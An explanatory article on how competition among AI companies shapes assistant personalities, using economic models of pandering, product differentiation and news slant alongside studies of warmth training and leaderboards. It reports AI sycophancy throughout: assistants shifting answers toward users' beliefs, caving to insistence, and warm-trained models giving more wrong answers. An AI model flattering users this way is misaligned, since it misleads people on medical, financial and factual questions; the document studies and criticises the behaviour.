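# Competition over AI personalities and the risk of pandering to users

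## How AI companies compete on personality, and what could go wrong

Companies that sell AI assistants compete on how their models behave as well as on what they can do. Some models sound warmer than others, some disagree with users more readily, and some lean further to one side on political questions. A model's *personality* is its stable pattern of such behavior. The term refers only to how the model answers, not to any inner life.

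OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Many people ask assistants about their business plans, their symptoms or their quarrels with a partner, and on such questions a pleasant answer can differ from an accurate one. The worry is that competition for users will favor agreeable assistants, even where users would have preferred honest ones had they known the difference. Economists and political scientists have long studied similar worries about newspapers and elected officials, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI assistants.

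### How a company sets a personality

Most of an AI model's personality comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a set of *reward signals* scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Deciding how much each signal counts is largely a choice of personality.

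OpenAI has used clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a reward signal in training. Before a release, it also gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's (an A/B test). The Wall Street Journal described training on user feedback at a much larger scale, in a passage that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then its main model, on a distillation of which answers they preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way did not do appreciably better on the company's internal tests of science or reasoning, so at least part of GPT-4o's popularity seems to have come from how it behaved.

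People usually give these signals when the answer arrives, before they find out whether the advice was any good. After withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that test users had liked, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

Companies also write down how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the spec as a target that current models do not fully meet. The rules include some hard limits and many *defaults*, which apply until someone asks for something else. A model can adjust its default tone to suit the conversation, but it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. It should therefore reply casually to a user who writes casually, but give a user who sounds hopeful the same facts as anyone else.

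Users can also adjust some of this themselves. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT lists a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In one sample question, a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour. The Efficient reply is that an hour's silence is not unusual and supports no conclusion. The Friendly reply is "probably", with the reassurance that this is no moral failing. Separate controls raise or lower warmth and enthusiasm. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) reported in October that the controls were still there and that almost none of the columnist's acquaintances had touched them. This is an anecdote, but if most users also leave the settings alone, the default matters far more than the alternatives, because nearly everyone gets the style the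 company chose.

### Why the behavior matters commercially

Personality can affect which assistant people try, how often they come back and whether they pay for it. OpenAI's conduct suggests it believes this. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, users protested that the new model sounded less friendly. OpenAI responded by letting them choose between models and promising a warmer GPT-5, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

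That October, OpenAI executives declared a "code orange", according to Gizmodo's summary of a New York Times story. They told staff that competition was intense and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and they set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Weeks later, chief executive Sam Altman issued a "code red", according to Newsday, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Other products would wait while staff improved ChatGPT's speed, reliability and *personalization*, which means using a profile, memory or settings to fit answers to each user. *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had made ChatGPT's default model more conversational.

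None of this proves that OpenAI sacrificed honesty to gain users. Daily use also rises when a product improves, and a warm answer can be true. OpenAI's Model Spec also commits the company to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Still, a company that tracks daily use and trains on clicks will notice quickly if agreement raises both, and outsiders can see little of how it responds.

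### Sycophancy, taste and pandering

*Sycophancy* means moving an answer toward what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. Flattery is sycophancy in the form of praise. In ancient Athens, sycophants were people who made false accusations for personal advantage, according to *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). The word still suggests calculation, but a model can fit the modern definition without any motive.

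*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives a computable definition of sycophancy. The model's best estimate, after weighing the evidence, differs from the answer the user expects by *t*, and the answer it gives differs from the expected answer by *r(t)*. The answer is sycophantic if |*r(t)*| < |*t*| and exaggerated if |*r(t)*| > |*t*|. Suppose a user hints that a certain diet does nothing, and the model's best estimate is a loss of 4 kg. An answer of 2 kg is sycophantic, 4 kg is truthful, and 6 kg is exaggerated. Because the benchmark is the model's own estimate, an honest mistake does not count as sycophancy, and neither does agreement with a user who happens to be right.

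Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to training, and Cheng and Reshidi list three versions of this explanation. First, the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Second, ordinary users tend to prefer them too, and models that learn from their reactions come to exploit this. Third, sycophancy increases with model size and with training to follow instructions. The second explanation ties sycophancy most directly to competition, because the users whose reactions train the model are also the customers.

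Measuring sycophancy is harder than defining it. Batzner and colleagues found five different methods in the literature, and none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behavior. They also found no clear line between sycophancy and personalization, which is a problem because much personalization is harmless. OpenAI (2025) draws its own line in the October version of its Model Spec. The factual part of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, but the assistant can simply have a friendly chat with a user who says they like anchovy ice cream.

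A workable test is whether users would still want the answer if they knew how it differed from the candid one. People who choose the Cynical style for the jokes would, but most people whose assistant praised a business plan and left out its fatal flaw would not. Some cases are harder to judge. Komando points out that a compliment in the first line makes people read the rest more kindly, so tone can change what a reader concludes even when all the facts are there.

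*Pandering* is the strategic version of the problem. It means giving people what they think is best for them while knowing that something else would serve them better. The technical sense comes from work on elections by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, who defined it in roughly those terms in 2001. Snyder (2011) retells one of their cases, in which Earl Warren, the governor of California, denounced a loyalty oath for university faculty, then championed one for all state employees seven months later, when he faced a difficult re-election. Later work by Shotts and Scott Ashworth traces the temptation to pander to an uneven burden of proof. Voters keep an official who made the popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if events prove it right.

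*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models how the desire to stay in office affects an official's decisions. The official knows which of two actions is better. Voters do not, but they think the popular one is better with probability *p*, which is above one half. If the official cares more about staying in office than about the decision itself, and voters will not learn before the election whether the decision was right, the official always takes the popular action. The decision is then right with probability *p*, as if the voters had made it themselves, and the official's expertise is wasted. Voters also learn nothing about the official, because good and bad officials act alike. Pandering officials even have reason to spend money on polls rather than on finding out which policy works. But if voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the decision was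 right, officials choose the better action.

Advisers can also pander when they and their clients agree on almost everything. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) gives an example with two projects. The first is worth 1 or 7 with equal odds, the second 4 or 6, and only the adviser knows the actual values. The adviser and client get the same value from whichever project the client accepts, but if the client walks away, the client gets, say, 5.2 and the adviser gets nothing. If the adviser always recommended the better project, the client would accept the first, knowing it was worth 7, but would walk away from the second, knowing only that it was worth 5 on average. To make a recommendation of the second project credible, the adviser has to recommend it less often. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser recommends the first a third of the time, although the second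 is worth more to both of them. An AI company is in the adviser's position when its users can switch to a rival's app.

### A game with two companies

An invented example shows how competition could produce pandering. Companies A and B have equally capable models and charge the same price. Each makes its assistant either candid or flattering, and 100 users then choose between the two assistants. If the companies make the same choice, they get 50 users each. If only one flatters, it gets 60. The table gives A's users first and B's second.

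| | B is candid | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| **A is candid** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A flatters** | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

A gets more users by flattering, whether B is candid (60 instead of 50) or also flatters (50 instead of 40). The same is true for B, so both flatter. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no participant gains by changing only its own choice. Here, a company that became candid by itself would drop from 50 users to 40.

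Both companies end up with 50 users, the same number they would have if both had been candid, so the only lasting change is in the advice people get. If users would be better off, by their own informed judgment, with two candid assistants, the outcome is a *pandering equilibrium*. The table can't establish that condition, because the numbers could be the same if the companies used emoji instead of flattery, and emoji are a harmless feature that people like. Identifying pandering therefore requires evidence beyond market shares about what users would choose if they knew what they were getting.

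Now suppose that users find out how the advice turned out, so when one company is candid and the other flatters, the candid one gets 55 users and the flatterer gets 45. If both behave the same way, each gets 50. Each company then does better by being candid whatever its rival does, so both choose candor without having become more scrupulous.

When only some users have learned, the result depends on how many. If a lone flatterer's share falls evenly from 60 to 45 as the fraction of users who have learned goes from none to all, it passes 50 when two-thirds have learned. If only half have learned, both companies still flatter. The switch is this abrupt partly because the game is crude, with only two companies and two choices. But learning has the same role here as news about the official's decision in Maskin and Tirole's model, and it will be quicker on some subjects than others. A user who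 gets a wrong answer about a tax deadline finds out when a fine arrives, but one who is told that his or her views on immigration are correct may never get comparable evidence of a mistake.

### Three feared outcomes

The outcome in the table is *common flattery*. Every company shifts toward flattering users, so switching assistants does not help someone who wants a straight answer.

With political lean, companies might instead move apart and cause *polarization*, each appealing to one camp by confirming what its members already believe, as newspapers do in some economic models. A single assistant could also polarize users, since personalization would let it lean left for one and right for another. But sycophancy does not automatically lead to polarization. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models two users with opposite leanings who consult an AI that tilts its message toward each of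 them. *Sophisticated* users expect the tilt and subtract it, so both move toward the same evidence and, on average, toward each other. *Naive* users underestimate the tilt and mistake the rest for evidence in their favor, so they converge less. If both users in the model make the same mistake, they end up further apart on average than they started only when the part of the tilt they fail to expect is more than half the distance between their original views.

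The last fear is *niche capture*, in which a company comes to depend on a small group with an unusually strong taste for validation or companionship, and shapes its model for them. Even a small group can matter. If 5% of users each bring in ten times as much revenue as each of the rest, they supply about a third of the total. A company that has lost its mainstream customers to a better model may have few other users to design for.

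More than one of these outcomes could occur in the same market. For instance, every assistant might praise users' work while their political views drift apart. The analysis therefore has to describe the product trait by trait, separating what all informed users want from what is a matter of taste, before it can predict what competing companies would do. Those predictions depend on a few facts about users, above all whether a lone flatterer gets 60 of them or 45, so the next step is to measure demand and then check the predictions against the assistants on sale. Remedies come last because they depend on the cause. Published test results might be enough to reduce the 60 to 45 if people mistake flattery for good advice, but they would change very little if people recognize flattery and want it anyway.

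## Sorting traits into quality and taste, and placing companies among users

Economists call a difference between products *vertical*, meaning a difference in quality, if all informed buyers would choose the same product at equal prices. They call it *horizontal*, meaning a difference in taste, if those buyers would split. Battery life is a vertical difference between two phones, and the color of the case is a horizontal one.

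A company that falls behind on quality becomes less attractive to every kind of customer, while changing a trait that is a matter of taste pleases some customers and puts off others. Predicting how competition will affect AI personalities therefore starts with deciding which traits are matters of quality and which are matters of taste.

### Which traits are quality and which are taste

Accuracy is the easiest to place. If two assistants cost the same, answer equally fast and sound alike, but one is right about tax deadlines more often, no informed user has a reason to pick the other. (Some people do enjoy having a mistaken belief confirmed, but that is a separate wish, which the economics of slanted news treats explicitly.)

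The preferred length of a response is mostly a matter of taste, and the same person may want two lines for one task and two pages for another. Because this preference changes with the task, it doesn't divide users into separate groups, so one adaptable model can serve nearly everyone.

Political lean is partly a matter of taste and partly a matter of quality. Informed people will continue to weigh liberty against equality differently because their values differ. But whether a minimum-wage law reduced employment is a question of fact, and an assistant that slants its answer toward one side is less accurate, even if people on that side enjoy it.

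Warmth is a matter of taste as long as the content of the answer stays the same. Whether companies can make an AI warmer without changing that content is disputed.

Readiness to disagree is the hardest trait to classify as quality or taste. Suppose that being contradicted does a user 1 unit of harm, in annoyance and lost time, and that a correct contradiction prevents a mistake that would do 10. If the assistant is right in a fraction *p* of its disagreements, the average disagreement is worth 10*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above one in ten. A user who feels sure of the subject might guess that *p* is one in twenty and choose an agreeable assistant, while a less confident user might guess one in two and choose a candid one. If *p* is really three in four, the average disagreement is worth 6.5 to each of them, and both would choose the candid assistant if they knew its record.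 A company watching their choices would conclude that their tastes differ, when the difference is in their estimates of *p*.

Readiness to disagree is still partly a matter of taste. If a correct contradiction saves the user only 1, as it might over the choice of a font, the average disagreement is worth −0.25, and a user who would rather not hear it is making no mistake. As the stakes rise, readiness to disagree becomes less a matter of taste and more a matter of quality. Users often learn how high the stakes were only afterwards, if at all.

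Informed users want disagreement that follows the evidence, so more disagreement is not always better. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a sycophancy test that includes a rule for each way of getting this wrong. One requires a model to keep a well-supported position when the user merely insists, and the other requires it to change position when the user supplies good new evidence. Under an ordinary prompt, the eight current models tested broke the insistence rule in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. No model ever broke the evidence rule. On this test, at least, current models are too yielding rather than too stubborn.

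### Can a company add warmth without losing accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions with checkable answers. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

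Almost any extra training can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warm replies were shorter, but the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. A buyer comparing models by these scores would probably have missed the problem.

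Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same source and added a missing comparison, a version trained on the original, unaltered replies. This version did about as badly as the warm one, or worse. A Llama model's score on a mathematics test fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the original replies but rose slightly to 0.41 after training on the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, both versions' scores fell by 0.09. The team blames a mismatch between the training conversations, which ran over several turns, and the tests, which mostly consisted of single factual or reasoning questions.

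The results of the cold comparison and the unrewritten one are hard to reconcile. One possible reason is that the unrewritten replies came from early versions of ChatGPT, while a newer model wrote both the warm and cold replies that Ibrahim and colleagues used. The models in the two studies also differed in size.

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that warmth can still have some role. When they trained on examples that better matched the tests, warm replies did little harm on mathematics or general facts. But the warm versions of all three models got worse, by 0.09 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. With training that varied the tone by task, the largest loss on that test was 0.08, and one model gained 0.20. None of this training fixed sycophancy, and every trained version still sided with the user more than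 90% of the time on a forced-choice test.

Pulipaka and colleagues give the best evidence on current models. In their test, a simulated user presses a point over five messages, and a judge model separately scores sycophancy and coldness, defined as failing to acknowledge or respect what the user has shared. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26.2% to 64.4% of the relevant conversations, and all but one were rarely cold. Telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4% but raised its coldness from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut its sycophancy to 24.9% with almost no coldness, and the team saw the same pattern in the three other models they tried. They had tuned this prompt by hand against the test's own scoring rules, so a company can't assume it would get the same result without similar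 work.

Warmth and accuracy therefore seem largely separable, though separating them takes effort, and the last reductions in sycophancy still make a model somewhat less warm. It is reasonable to treat warmth as taste and candor on important questions as quality. But a company that competes on warmth by the easiest method may lose candor without deciding to flatter anyone.

### Competing on quality

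If candor is a form of quality, some companies may still supply less of it than they could. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) why this can happen even when quality costs nothing. In their model, companies decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set prices. Buyers agree on which product is better but have different incomes, so some will pay more for it than others. Two companies with equal quality would undercut each other until neither made a profit. In the main case, exactly two companies enter, choose different qualities, and both make a profit.

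In a simplified version, suppose each user values a unit of quality at *v*, which is spread evenly between 1 and 5 across users. Company A offers quality 3 at price *P*, company B offers quality 2 at price *Q*, and neither has any costs. A user prefers A if 3*v* − *P* is more than 2*v* − *Q*, or equivalently if *v* is more than *P* − *Q*. A therefore earns *P*(5 − *P* + *Q*)/4 per user in the market, and B earns *Q*(*P* − *Q* − 1)/4. A's best price is (5 + *Q*)/2 and B's is (*P* − 1)/2, and both hold when *P* is 3 and *Q* is 1. Three-quarters of users then buy from A, which earns 2.25 per user in the market, while B earns 0.25.

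B could raise its quality to 3 for free, and all its customers would like that. But B earns more by keeping its quality lower, because if the two products were identical, the price war would drive both prices to zero and B would earn nothing.

Applied to AI, this suggests a market in which paying users get candid models and the rest get flattering ones. A company that offers both a free and a paid version has a similar motive, because equally frank advice from the free version would give users less reason to subscribe. This is a theoretical possibility, not an observed pattern, and several things could prevent it. Users will pay extra for candor only if they recognize it as better, and many may see it as a matter of taste when they choose. A company that runs the same model for everyone gives free users the same candor as paying users. The order could even reverse, with flattery as the premium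 product, if the people who most want validation are also willing to pay the most.

### Competing on taste

The standard model of differences in taste comes from Harold Hotelling, who in 1929 imagined two shops choosing where to locate on a street. The street can also represent a trait, with the most reserved manner at 0 and the most effusive at 1. Each user has a favorite point, and the *mismatch cost*, the user's loss from not getting their ideal product, rises with the assistant's distance from that point.

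Hotelling assumed that this cost rises in proportion to distance and concluded that the shops would crowd together. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979), Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse showed that his argument fails because no pair of prices is stable when the shops are close together but not at the same spot. They assumed instead that the cost rises with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples it. Under that assumption, stable prices always exist, and the shops move apart instead of crowding together.

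To derive this, let users be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Company A is at *a* and company B is further right at *b*. Each sets a *margin*, *M* for A and *N* for B, which is its price minus its cost of serving a user. With a mismatch cost of *k* times the squared distance, the user at *x* is indifferent between them when

*M* + *k*(*x* − *a*)² = *N* + *k*(*b* − *x*)²

Solving for *x* gives the boundary between their customers:

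*x* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*N* − *M*)/(2*k*(*b* − *a*))

Users to the left of *x* choose A, so A earns *Mx* per user in the market and B earns *N*(1 − *x*). If each company sets its best margin given the other's, the margins are

*M* = *k*(*b* − *a*)(2 + *a* + *b*)/3 and *N* = *k*(*b* − *a*)(4 − *a* − *b*)/3

Both contain the distance *b* − *a*. The further apart the companies are, the fewer customers each can win by cutting its price, so both keep their prices high.

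Now let *k* be 12. When the companies are at the two ends, the formulas give each a margin of 12. Users are at most one-half away from the nearer company, the average squared distance is 1/12, and the average mismatch cost is 1.00. When the companies are at the quarter points, users are at most one-quarter away, so the average squared distance falls to 1/48 and the average mismatch cost to 0.25.

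| Positions | Margin of each company | Average mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Both at 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The quarter points fit users best, but companies that set their own prices won't stay there. Suppose both companies start at the ends, where each earns 6 per user in the market, and A moves in to 1/4. A's share of users rises from 50% to about 54%, but B is now a closer rival and cuts its margin to 8.25. A's own margin falls to 9.75, and its earnings drop to 5.28. Moving toward the rival lowers A's earnings from any starting point, because they equal *k*(*b* − *a*)(2 + *a* + *b*)²/18, which shrinks as *a* approaches *b*. So both companies go to the ends. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, uses this game to test the economic reasoning of language models, partly because the answer contradicts the intuition that companies should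 cluster near their customers.

Two companies selling subscriptions thus have a reason to exaggerate their differences, which is to avoid a price war. If the line represents political lean, the companies would move further apart than their users want, even though nobody in the model wants to be misled.

Free products remove that motive. If every user brings in the same revenue, from advertising for instance, each company wants as many users as possible. Starting from the quarter points, A can move to the center and take 62.5% of users. B then has to follow, and both stop moving only when they reach 1/2. The average mismatch cost is again 1.00, the same as when the companies were at the ends. Users no longer pay, but they have a choice of two identical assistants instead of two exaggerated ones. The companies also move to the center if both charge a fixed price.

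The center is the middle of users' tastes and need not be neutral. When tastes are unevenly spread, two companies with free assistants move to the median user, and if most people like a good deal of praise, so does the median user. The result also assumes that everyone keeps using an assistant however poorly it suits them. If users with tastes far from the center would stop instead, companies have some reason to spread out to keep them.

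Where companies settle also depends on how many there are. *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (Babel, Milionis and Xue, 2026), a paper about where blockchain operators locate their computers, summarizes the classic results for models without prices. Two companies meet in the middle, three have no stable set of positions, and four or more can spread out. With four, two settle at each quarter point, which brings the average mismatch cost back down to 0.25. The market for assistants has more than two serious competitors, so assistants are less likely to become identical than the two-company model suggests. A company can also occupy several points by offering a choice of personalities.

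Real assistants differ in many traits at once. Andreas Irmen and Jacques-François Thisse studied this case in *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces* (1998) and found that when buyers care sufficiently more about one trait than the others, two companies that set prices differ as much as possible on that trait and choose the middle on the rest.

Suppose the companies are at opposite ends of the main trait, and add a second trait whose cost parameter is 6 instead of 12. Their distance on the main trait keeps their margins at 12, and taking opposite ends of the second trait too would not raise them. But moving from an end of the second trait to its center lowers the average user's mismatch with a company's assistant from 2.0 to 0.5. This attracts as many users as a price cut of 1.5, so both companies move to the center. Being close to the average taste on a minor trait therefore works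 much like quality.

The prediction for AI depends on which trait matters most when people choose a model. If they care most about whether it is better suited to programming or to writing, companies will differ on that and share a similar, broadly popular manner, which could well be flattering. If they care most about political lean, companies will differ on politics and may be equally polite.

### Models of sameness and variety in AI markets

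Hotelling's model treats each user's choice as independent of everyone else's, but people sometimes want an assistant because others don't use it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, illustrates this with the word game Scattergories, in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Two players who consult the same chatbot will probably both write "salmon", so one of them may do better with a different chatbot, even a slightly worse one.

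Raghavan proves that stronger competition of this kind produces more variety, but less than would be best for the players as a group. In an invented example, two players each name a fish and can score only if their answers differ. Salmon then scores 1, while an obscure fish that others might reject scores 0.6 on average. If each player picks salmon with probability *q*, the average score is 1 − *q* for salmon and 0.6*q* for the obscure fish. The two are equal when *q* is 0.625. The players' combined score would be highest if *q* were 0.5, but a player who writes "salmon" doesn't count the harm of spoiling the other player's answer. When Raghavan had language models play the game, which model did best depended on the amount of competition, and the results suggested that weaker models would keep some of the market.

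This pressure toward variety comes from users who compete with one another using what the models produce, such as advertisers who need a slogan nobody else has. Someone who asks about a rash loses nothing if others get the same answer. Raghavan's result is therefore a good reason to expect variety in creative tools, but a much weaker reason to expect it in how assistants give personal advice.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies companies that choose which model to offer from a common pool. Each user goes to the company whose model scores higher for that type of user, and a company earns more when it attracts more users and serves them better. In one example, half the users are type A and half are type B. The first model scores 0.90 for type A and 0.35 for type B, and the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. The second is much better on average, yet two companies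 end up offering one each. The company with the first model attracts all the type A users and earns 0.45. It would earn only 0.41 if it switched to the second model and split all the users evenly with its rival.

They then add a third model to the pool, both companies switch to it, and average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84. This would happen if the new model scored 0.91 for type A users and 0.77 for type B users. The company serving type A switches first because its current model scores only 0.90 for them. The other company was earning 0.40 from type B, but can now earn 0.42 by offering the same new model and serving half of all users. Type A users gain 0.01 and type B users lose 0.03. If type B users wanted frank criticism, they would have lost their preferred assistant even though demand for flattery had not risen.

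The same study also included a simulated market of image generators adapted from a common base. Adding a model made the market more varied only when it differed enough from the existing ones, and adding a strong near-copy of the leading model made the market more uniform. In this simulation, user welfare rose with the number of companies but never reached the best achievable level. The paper also shows that adding companies can lower welfare in some markets, so the number of competitors is a poor measure of how well users are served.

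### Evidence from Arena and OpenRouter

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested whether AI companies are converging. Their first source was Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. The data covered 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026.

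Between July 2024 and September 2026, the performance gap in rating points between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66%. Companies also tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind. When a company released a new model, each additional 10 points it had trailed by in a category was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement, after adjusting for the company's usual progress in that category and for the time period.

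To compare strengths, the researchers took each company's top-rated model and removed the effects of its overall level and of how high ratings run in each category. The resulting profile shows where a company does better or worse than its general standing would predict. In 29 of 104 combinations of company and category, the company was above or below that expectation in every quarter. For instance, Cohere was consistently strong in creative writing. Google and Meta had similar profiles, stronger in creative writing and long conversations than in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different group. Overall, profiles became more distinct at first and then less distinct, so some convergence may be under way here too, though the researchers found little sign of one uniform profile.

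Usage has also spread across companies. OpenRouter is a service that gives customers access to many companies' models in one place. Raman and colleagues measured how evenly customers used these models by calculating the *effective number* of companies, which would be 4 if four companies had equal shares and closer to 1 if one dominated. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically, so the figure may be weak evidence about people who open the same chat app every day.

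This study's categories measure how well models do at tasks, not their personalities. Arena's voters may also reward a pleasant style, but the analysis doesn't separate style from skill. Two models could have different strengths in coding but flatter users equally, or have identical ratings but differ greatly in how often they disagree with users.

Still, narrower gaps in capability probably make personality matter more. Suppose two equally priced assistants, A and B, are at opposite ends of the Hotelling line, again with *k* at 12, and all users value A's better model equally. If that advantage is worth 12, A wins everyone, even the users whose tastes are closest to B's. If it shrinks to 3, A gets 62.5% of users, and the rest choose B because they prefer its manner.

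## Adding the wish to be agreed with: the newspaper model

In Hotelling's model, people differ over the manner they like, but nobody wants false information. Some readers, though, enjoy news that confirms what they already believe. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) added this wish to a Hotelling model of competing newspapers and found that accuracy depends less on the number of newspapers than on whether readers disagree.

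In the model, readers who want only information, not agreement, get unslanted news whether there is one newspaper or two, and competition only lowers the price. Most economists would expect this result.

### The slant a reader likes best

*Slant* is the gap between what a source reports and what its evidence shows. Suppose a newspaper has evidence that a new law created *d* thousand jobs, and it reports *n* = *d* + *s*, where *s* is the slant. For a reader who believes the figure is *b*, reading the paper is worth

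*u* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *u* is the basic value of reading the news and *P* is the price. The weight χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, which takes effort to see through. The weight φ measures how much the reader dislikes a report far from *b*.

A small step of slant toward the reader's belief raises the cost of slant at the rate 2χ*s* and lowers the cost of disagreement at the rate 2φ(*b* − *d* − *s*). The reader's favorite slant is where the two rates are equal:

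*s* = φ/(χ + φ) × (*b* − *d*)

The reader wants the paper's report to sit a fixed fraction of the way from the evidence to the reader's belief. That fraction is zero when φ is zero and one when χ is zero, in which case the reader wants the paper to print the belief itself.

Let φ be 1 and χ be 3, which makes the fraction one-quarter. The evidence shows that the law created no jobs, so *d* is 0, but the reader believes it created 8,000. An honest report of 0 lowers this reader's utility by 64, all from disagreement. A report of 8 lowers it by 192, all from slant. A report of 2 lowers it by 48, with 12 from slant and 36 from disagreement, and every other report lowers it by more.

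A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One has a headline about fears of recession, gives the number of people who lost work and the new rate but not the old one, and quotes a critic of the government. The other has a headline about a coming turnaround, reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points without giving either rate, and quotes an optimistic investment strategist.

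### When everyone believes the same thing

Each newspaper commits to a rule for slanting and then sets a price. Readers choose a paper knowing roughly what its rule will give them. Let *u* be 200, and assume that producing a copy costs nothing.

If every reader believes 8, a monopolist prints the report they like best, which is 2, and charges 152, everything it is worth to them. A second paper entering the market also prints 2. Reporting 0 would reduce the paper's value to readers by 64 rather than 48, so it would have to charge 16 less than its rival to keep them. Since the two papers are identical, each undercuts the other until the price reaches zero. Readers save 152 but are as misinformed as before, and more papers would not change this.

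Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs as an example, because nearly everyone in a country may hold the same view of a foreign power. Crime is another, when most readers sympathize with the prosecution of a group they dislike.

### When readers disagree

Now let beliefs run evenly from −8, meaning that the law destroyed 8,000 jobs, to 8. Each reader's favorite report is a quarter of his or her belief, so favorites run from −2 to 2. A monopolist that serves everyone reports 0 and charges 136, the most that readers at either end will pay. (It serves everyone only if *u* is at least 192. Below that, it would earn more by raising the price and losing the readers at the ends.)

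The monopolist is accurate here partly by luck. If the evidence were 4, it would report 3, because even a reader who believes 0 dislikes having to change that belief.

Two rival papers report −3 and 3 and charge 96. Both reports are more extreme than the one even the most extreme reader likes best. Like Hotelling's shops, the papers move apart because distance weakens price competition. The shops had to stop at the ends of the street, but the papers face no such limit.

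Suppose the papers start at −2 and 2, the positions that the readers at the two ends like best. Each charges 64 and sells to half the readers, so it earns 32 per reader in the market. If the left-hand paper moves out to −3, its share falls to 46%, but competition between the papers weakens and it can charge 73.3. Its earnings rise to 33.6. Once the papers are at −3 and 3, each earns 48. If the left-hand paper then moved to −4, it would earn only 47.1, because the loss of readers would outweigh the higher price.

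| Readers' beliefs | Newspapers | Reports | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 8 | One | 2 | 152 |
| All at 8 | Two | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| From −8 to 8 | One | 0 | 136 |
| From −8 to 8 | Two | −3 and 3 | 96 |

In the divided market, competition makes the news less accurate and less to readers' taste. Readers' average loss from slant and disagreement rises from 21.3 to 33.3, but they are still better off by their own reckoning because the price falls by 40. A company that owned both papers would have no rival to distance itself from, so it would place them no further apart than −2 and 2.

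The model implies that a newspaper's slant is a poor guide to what its readers think, and that adding a moderate outlet to a market can backfire. Mullainathan and Shleifer warn that more Western news in the Arab world might attract mainly people who already sympathized with it, and push existing channels further in the opposite direction.

### What someone who reads both papers learns

Although each rival is badly slanted, a person who reads both can recover the truth. In the model, the evidence is a long list of facts, some favorable to the law and some unfavorable, and a paper slants by leaving facts out. The paper at 3 drops unfavorable facts and the paper at −3 drops favorable ones, so each prints the facts the other leaves out.

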